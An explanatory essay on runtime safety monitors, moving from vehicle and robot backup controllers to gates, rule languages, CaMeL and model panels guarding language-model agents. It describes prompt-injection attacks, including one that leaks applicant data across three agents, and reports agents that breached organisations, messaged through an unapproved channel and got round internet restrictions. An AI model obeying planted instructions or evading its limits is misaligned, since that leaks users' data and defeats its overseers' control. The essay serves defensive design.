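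Uber later removed the pause, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and kept Volvo's system on. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this result is weak evidence about what would happen at 45 mph.

### Safe actions that a cautious monitor forbids

A monitor can also intervene needlessly even when its sensors and its rule are both correct. The backup controller's guarantee has to cover the worst conditions the designer allowed for, and actual conditions are usually better. Engineers call this conservatism. If a car's sensors reach only 26.3 metres ahead, it can safely drive at 15 m/s on a dry road, where it brakes at 6 m/s². A monitor that always assumes a wet road, where the car brakes at 4 m/s², must limit it to 12.6 m/s, which is 16% slower than necessary whenever the road is dry.

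Some recent work tries to reduce false alarms and lost performance. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) studied a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Its backup controller can recover from some positions only if the path bends the right way, so the region that is safe for every possible bend is small. They therefore calculated in advance a separate recoverable region for each range of bends. While driving, the robot uses only the regions that apply to the path just ahead.

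They also gave the robot two backup controllers. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and returns to the path sooner. The monitor lets the main controller continue as long as at least one backup could recover. To test this, they ran 1,000 simulations of each arrangement with a fault that reversed the main controller's steering.

| Backup | Average distance off the path at takeover | Largest distance off the path at takeover | Average recovery time |
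|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only | 0.41 m | 0.60 m | 2.8 s |
| Fast only | 0.39 m | 0.66 m | 2.3 s |
| Both | 0.44 m | 0.71 m | 2.5 s |

In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, having both backups let the main controller drift about 12% further on average than having the fast one alone, a useful but modest gain. The simulated robot never went beyond the 1-metre limit.

The real robot was harder to keep on its path. With a lookahead of only one control step (0.05 seconds), it strayed more than 11 metres off the path in the worst case. Ten steps were enough for either backup alone, but with both, the robot exceeded the limit in three of 43 interventions. With 15 steps, it stayed within 0.7 metres of the path in every test. But a longer lookahead also makes the monitor intervene earlier, which removes some of the freedom that the second backup had provided.

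Jäger and colleagues also had to choose between missed hazards and false alarms when they estimated how sharply the path bends. If the estimate uses only a few nearby path points, it follows sharp bends closely, but noise causes needless interventions. Using many points smooths out the noise but can make a sharp bend look gentle, so the monitor may act too late. They used many points on the real robot to avoid false alarms.

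In their last test, a neural network trained to copy a human driver steered the robot around an urban track, with the monitor looking 12 steps ahead. Over three runs, the backup took over once per run on average, for about a second at most. They excluded interventions at the start and end of the track, which they attributed to discontinuities there. Three runs on one track can't establish a typical rate, but they suggest that a monitor can interfere little when the model drives well and the recoverable region is large. By contrast, the monitor in Guérin and colleagues' driving simulator cut the time the car spent driving by 80%.

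A system could also learn when to hand over control. If the learned rule can only switch earlier than the proven limit, a mistake can reduce performance but not safety. A rule that can delay the switch beyond that limit needs its own safety evidence, which again raises the difficulty of testing a learned model.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

A needless intervention does little harm if the machine can safely stop. Nesti and colleagues' rover was fail-silent, meaning it could do this. After a safety stop, the network could not drive again until a person acknowledged the stop. Their pendulum would have fallen over if control had stopped, so its backup had to keep balancing it. The backup was still very simple. It multiplied four measured errors by four fixed numbers and added the results.

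A car on a motorway needs a backup that does much more. At 30 m/s, full braking at 6 m/s² takes five seconds and 75 metres, and something has to steer the car during that time. Stopping in a traffic lane is also dangerous. To reach the hard shoulder, the backup has to find the lane's edge, judge gaps in the traffic and perhaps cross another lane. Designers wanted a learned model for exactly these tasks. The Boeing 777's backup is a complete set of flight-control laws.

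A fail-operational backup that needs its own perception network may be almost as hard to verify as the main system, which would remove the main reason for using a monitor.

Designers can reduce the difficulty by preparing a safe fallback in advance. Jäger and colleagues mention versions of Simplex that check sequences of commands during operation and switch to a stored safe sequence if a check takes too long. A car could similarly keep storing a checked path to the hard shoulder while its sensors are working. If the main system failed, a fairly simple controller could follow the latest stored path. But the path would soon become outdated, because a gap in the next lane can close within a second or two.

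### Switching back and forth

When the backup controller brings a vehicle back inside the permitted region, the monitor returns control to the network, which may steer it straight out again. Rapid switching of this kind, called chattering, makes the ride jerky and wears out brakes and motors. It can also make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away, as Nesti and colleagues did with the pendulum. Designers can also keep the backup in control for a minimum time. To prevent chattering between their two backups, Jäger and colleagues allowed a switch only to a backup with a shorter guaranteed recovery time, which limits the number of switches in each recovery. They also tried three thresholds for returning control to the main controller and found no consistent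 difference, probably because the main controller regains control in an inner region well within the recoverable region.

Another approach is to blend the two controllers' commands:

u = (1 − σ) × u_model + σ × u_backup

The weight σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the vehicle approaches the limit. This avoids a sudden switch but can produce an action that neither controller would output. If the network steers 10° left around an obstacle and the backup steers 10° right, weighting them equally gives 0°, and the car drives straight into the obstacle.

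None of these methods fixes a persistent fault. In the tests on the real robot, Jäger and colleagues injected between five and ten faults in each setting but counted as many as 28 interventions, so some faults probably triggered several. A designer can limit how many times the network gets control back. Once the network reaches that limit, the backup finishes the journey or stops the vehicle.

The share of time the backup spends in control can be a misleading measure of how disruptive false alarms are. If each of the 3.6 false alarms an hour lasts four seconds, the backup is in control for only 0.4% of the time, but few passengers would accept a car that braked hard for no reason about every 17 minutes.

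### Training a model with its monitor active

Some mistakes a model makes during reinforcement learning would wreck a real machine. A monitor that runs during training can prevent this, but the model may learn to rely on the monitor.

A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s shows why. If the network brakes gently at 3 m/s², it must start 37.5 metres away and takes 5 seconds to stop. If it keeps driving until the monitor intervenes at 26.3 metres, the car covers the same distance in 3.75 seconds. A training process that rewards fast journeys and doesn't penalise interventions will therefore favour a network that keeps driving towards obstacles and leaves the braking to the monitor.

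*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) trained 880 agents to compare training with four kinds of run-time assurance to training with none. The large number helps because reinforcement learning results can vary widely between training runs, so a small comparison may mostly reflect luck.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) gives more specific results for a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor drone. Its agents choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. Without the monitor, they needed between 1.27 and 1.84 times as many control steps per episode. According to the paper, this is because the monitor let the agents learn strategies with long waits, which they couldn't learn from the reward alone.

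In *Learning When to Act*, the monitor intervened on 80.6% of steps when the waiting time was fixed and the pendulum's agent learned only the action. The system stayed safe, but it behaved essentially like a conventional controller, and the learned model contributed very little. The paper also describes the monitor as a safety floor that the trained agent can use in service, so some reliance on it is intended.

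It is risky for a model to rely on its monitor, even if the monitor is always on. If a monitor fails on one demand in 10,000 and the model needs it once in 1,000 hours, one danger goes unhandled every 10 million hours on average. If the model learns to use the monitor ten times an hour, this rises to one every 1,000 hours.

Developers can measure how much a trained model depends on its monitor by running the model in simulation with the monitor switched off. They can also penalise each intervention during training, so that the model learns not to need it. But the model may then learn to avoid only the mistakes that the monitor already catches, which is the effect that concerned Terrosi and colleagues.

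### The Defense Department's list of costs

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends run-time assurance for testing military systems but lists five drawbacks: a more complex system, heavier computation, the difficulty of defining the safety boundary, the overhead of observing a running system, and additional verification. The list doesn't include needless interventions or conservatism, which may be the largest drawbacks for a passenger car.

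A monitor can need little computation during operation. The decision program on Jäger and colleagues' robot took 0.03 milliseconds on average, and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, of each 50-millisecond control period. But they had done most of the computation at design time. Calculating the recoverable regions for one version of the backup took about 100 minutes on a laptop, and they considered 24 versions.

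That robot's state consisted of only two numbers, its distance from the path and its heading error. As with shields, each extra number multiplies the work. The Department of Defense considers it a significant challenge to define a boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time.

The added complexity is harder to measure. Nesti and colleagues needed one processor core for the pendulum's safety software and two for the rover's. They also had to divide the rover's sensors and ports between the trusted and untrusted sides, which complicated testing and debugging. Getting the two sides to communicate properly took several attempts.

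The additional verification has to cover the monitor, the backup and the connections between systems. After the Tempe crash, Uber and Volvo engineers worked out which system's braking commands should have priority in which circumstances, and every such rule needs testing too.

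## Whether the same design works for language-model agents

Jäger and colleagues' robot had a state of two numbers, and equations predicted how both would change. A language-model agent has no such state or equations. It is a program in which a language model reads a request, picks a software tool (such as an email account or a cloud provider's control system), reads what the tool returns, and repeats this until it finishes the task.

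A language-model agent's inputs can be any text, so nobody can write a table of allowed ranges like the one for a landing aircraft. No equation gives the next state either. A braking monitor can calculate where a car will be in a tenth of a second, but the effect of an email depends on who reads it and what they do next. Whether an action is safe also often depends on its meaning. The same command to delete old backups is routine if the newer ones work and a disaster if they don't.

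The Simplex proof only partly applies to language-model agents, because it requires a set of recoverable states and a way to predict whether an action leaves that set. But a hand-written program can still check each action before it takes effect. Unlike a car, software can often wait a second or two for the check.

### Limits for an agent that changes cloud settings

Suppose an online shop rents servers from a cloud provider, and an agent adjusts them when the site gets slow. Only a small procedural program, the gate, has the password to the provider account, so the agent sends it each proposed change. The shop has six servers, and the agent proposes twelve.

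| Check | Rule | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed operations | Set the number of servers, or set the retention period for backups | Sets the number of servers |
| Typed arguments | A named server group and a whole number from 2 to 20 | Shop group, 12 |
| Spending limit | At most $100 a day in added cost | 6 servers × $0.50 × 24 hours = $72 |
| Rate limit | At most four changes an hour | Second change this hour |
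| Dry run | The provider's preview shows no deletions and no effect outside the named group | Six servers added |

The change passes, so the gate saves the old setting and applies the new one. If more than 2% of page requests fail in the next ten minutes, the gate goes back to six servers. This rollback does the job of the backup controller.

Several of these limits hold regardless of what the language model outputs. The shop can't run more than 20 servers, so its server bill can't exceed $240 a day. The agent can't open a firewall, because the gate has no operation for that. If an engineer takes half an hour to answer an alarm, the agent can make at most four changes in the meantime. Engineers can also test the gate like any other procedural code.

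The limits give much less protection against harm from an operation they allow. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an attacker could trick an agent that has permission to send email into sending confidential data in a plausible message.

### A change that passes every check and is still wrong

A week later, the company asks the agent to cut storage costs, and the agent proposes keeping database backups for 7 days instead of 90. The operation is on the list, and 7 days is within the allowed range of 7 to 365. The cost goes down. The dry run shows one changed setting and no deletions, because the provider doesn't remove expired backups until that night. The shop keeps working, so nothing triggers the rollback.

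But a fault began corrupting customer orders ten days ago, and nobody has noticed. By morning, every remaining backup contains corrupted orders. The gate can set the retention period back to 90 days, but that doesn't recover the deleted backups.

An engineer could add a rule that the agent may never shorten the period, but then the agent couldn't shorten it even when a privacy law required a shorter one. The rule also wouldn't cover the next case nobody had thought of. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a similar mistake. An agent that has to free disk space finds a directory called "active", assumes from the name that it holds backups in progress, and deletes the database's only current restore points. The command is well formed, and the agent has permission to run it.

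Rollback is therefore a weaker backup than brakes. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) proposes that a system classify each action as reversible or irreversible, and prepare a compensating action for each irreversible one. A gate could then require a person's approval only for irreversible actions, though someone has to recognise that changing a retention period is one of them.

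### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies an event, the conditions to check and the response. One example runs before any money transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or make the language model reconsider.

Hand-written rules stopped every hazardous task in a robot benchmark with ten categories of hazard, such as pouring water onto a laptop, but the success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task.

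That is a small drawback, but Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from risk descriptions in the benchmarks. The result shows that the language can express those hazards, though it gives little evidence of how well rules would work against hazards their writer hadn't seen described.

Their test on an agent that writes and runs code gave less clear results. According to totals from the published table, the agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky requests, and the rules flagged 333. Of the unflagged programs, 58 came from two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the fault the request asked for. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 91%. Human reviewers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless.

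Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in new cases, but some recognised only the sensitive files in the examples o1 had seen. One of its rules for robots banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

### CaMeL's separation of plan and data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, deals with one specific danger. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent's language model follows them as if the user had given them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL works:

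1. A "privileged" language model sees the user's request, but none of the outside data, and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make.
2. A "quarantined" language model, which has no tools, reads the outside data and extracts values from it.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, hand-written policies check those labels and allow or deny the call.

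Suppose the user wants to tell Bob that a meeting is at three, and Bob's address is in a channel's messages. The program reads the messages, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the note. A planted message that says "forward the payroll file" can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the steps without seeing the message. This guarantee is like the Simplex proof in that it holds for any text an attacker could write.

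The attacker can still supply a false address for Bob. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients prevents this, but it blocks the honest version of the task too, since Bob's real address comes from the same messages. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one of the models. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

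The design can't stop some attacks. If the user tells the agent to make whatever payment a document specifies, the agent has to follow the document's instructions, and a label that records their origin doesn't show whether they are honest. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independent systems fail on much the same few cases, and interprets this as a limit of the whole approach. The system in *Bounded Agents* (2026), which enforces rules by type of action, has a related weakness. In 78% of its remaining failures, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user.

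CaMeL also checks each tool call separately, so it has no natural way to enforce a rule such as "if you open an incident ticket, you must eventually close it or pass it on". Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole program before the agent calls any tool, using a model checker, which examines every path through the program. Their checker caught all seven unsafe plans they wrote for a security team's agent, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They chose the plans to fall outside what CaMeL can check, so the result doesn't show how common such plans are.

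### Task success and added cost

Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with optional planted attacks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49. CaMeL and their checker both blocked 17 harmless plans, and another 22 plans passed both sets of checks but didn't do what the user had asked. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. The paper presents a rival design, so the 29 may partly reflect how well CaMeL was adapted.

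CaMeL seems to reduce the success rate less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it with five models on 112 tasks from another benchmark, in which several agents work together. The success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They had switched the policies off, so the drop comes from the separation alone.

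The choice of policy can matter as much as the choice of model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies with the same enforcement program. The agent completed 62.5% of harmless tasks under one policy and 33.2% under the other.

CaMeL also makes the language models process more text. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task took 2.8 times as much input and 2.7 times as much output with CaMeL as with an undefended agent. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) timed three other designs, which took 1.2, 3.7 and 7.3 times as long as an undefended agent.

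### Learned classifiers as monitors

Since rules can't judge meaning, designers also use learned models as monitors. A classifier reads a proposed action or an incoming message and estimates whether it is dangerous. Given the relevant facts, it could in principle flag that shortening the retention period is a bad idea this week. It offers no guarantee, because its answer depends on learned behaviour, just as the agent's does.

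He and Yu compared both kinds of check on changes to cloud systems. Their own design sends each change to a panel of two to seven language models. The models come from different families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. The panel can read but not act, and some members have a veto. A separate gate makes the change only if the votes reach a threshold that is higher for riskier changes.

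| Who approves the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel built from one small model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The rules received only the structured request, while the models also received the evidence behind it, which probably explains much of the difference. The mixed panel's result is impressive, but He and Yu generated all 500 scenarios from templates and set the labelling criteria themselves. The 0.3% comes from 120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times. Even if the panel had rejected all 120, the 3/n rule would only support the claim that the miss rate is below 2.5%. Correlated errors are a concern here too. In a stress test with fully correlated failures, the panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

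Testing a classifier against attackers is harder still, because they look for inputs unlike the test cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, with no defence around it, resisted all 949 planted attacks in their tests. They warn against reading this as general robustness, because stronger attacks designed for a particular target have had some success against every frontier model in a large test. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the testers thought of, so they can concentrate on whether the interpreter and policies work as specified.

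*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that learned checks on agents that operate a computer through its screen face the familiar trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. Narrow checks missed attacks, and broad ones blocked too much legitimate work. Even when tuned to accept many false alarms, the strongest check in the paper missed an attack that altered the screen image.

A designer can combine rules with a classifier by letting the classifier reject changes the rules allow but never approve changes the rules forbid, so its mistakes can't loosen those rules.

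### Assuring AI-run networks

Belter and Głąbowski consider mobile networks in which several AI controllers share the same equipment. In their example, one controller plans to switch off a radio carrier to save energy while traffic is low, and the monitor correctly approves the plan. Before the controller acts, another predicts a surge in traffic that will require the carrier's capacity, so the decision is wrong by the time it takes effect.

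Belter and Głąbowski propose storing each decision with the assumptions behind it and rechecking them just before execution. The monitor can then accept, modify, delay or reject the action, or reverse it later. The control loop must leave time for this check as well as for making and carrying out the decision. Some of these loops run every 10 milliseconds to one second, so He and Yu's panel, which took a median of 1.45 seconds even for low-risk changes, would be too slow for them. Belter and Głąbowski present an architecture and a formal model but no experiments, so nobody yet knows how many conflicts the design would catch or how long its checks would take.

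### Routes around the limits

He and Yu's proof that no change can bypass their gate assumes that every change has to go through it. The shop's gate relies on the same assumption. If someone leaves a second password in a file that the agent can read, the agent could use it to get around the spending limit.

Peters-Gill and colleagues show how easily such a gap can appear between individually secure components. They connected three agents, all protected by CaMeL, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the database, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent correctly treated the result as untrusted data, but then pasted it into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Passing data between agents through a separate channel closed this gap.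 In their benchmark, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL alone, and none with CaMeL and the separate channel.

Limits have also failed at the companies that build the most capable agents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The same month, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that these supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages through an unapproved channel. In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses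 internet curbs* (2026).

These cases show that engineers have to check the passwords, network settings and connections around a run-time limit as carefully as its code, and check them again whenever the agent gets a new tool. They don't show that run-time limits are useless for agents, since a limit can't stop an action that never passes through it.
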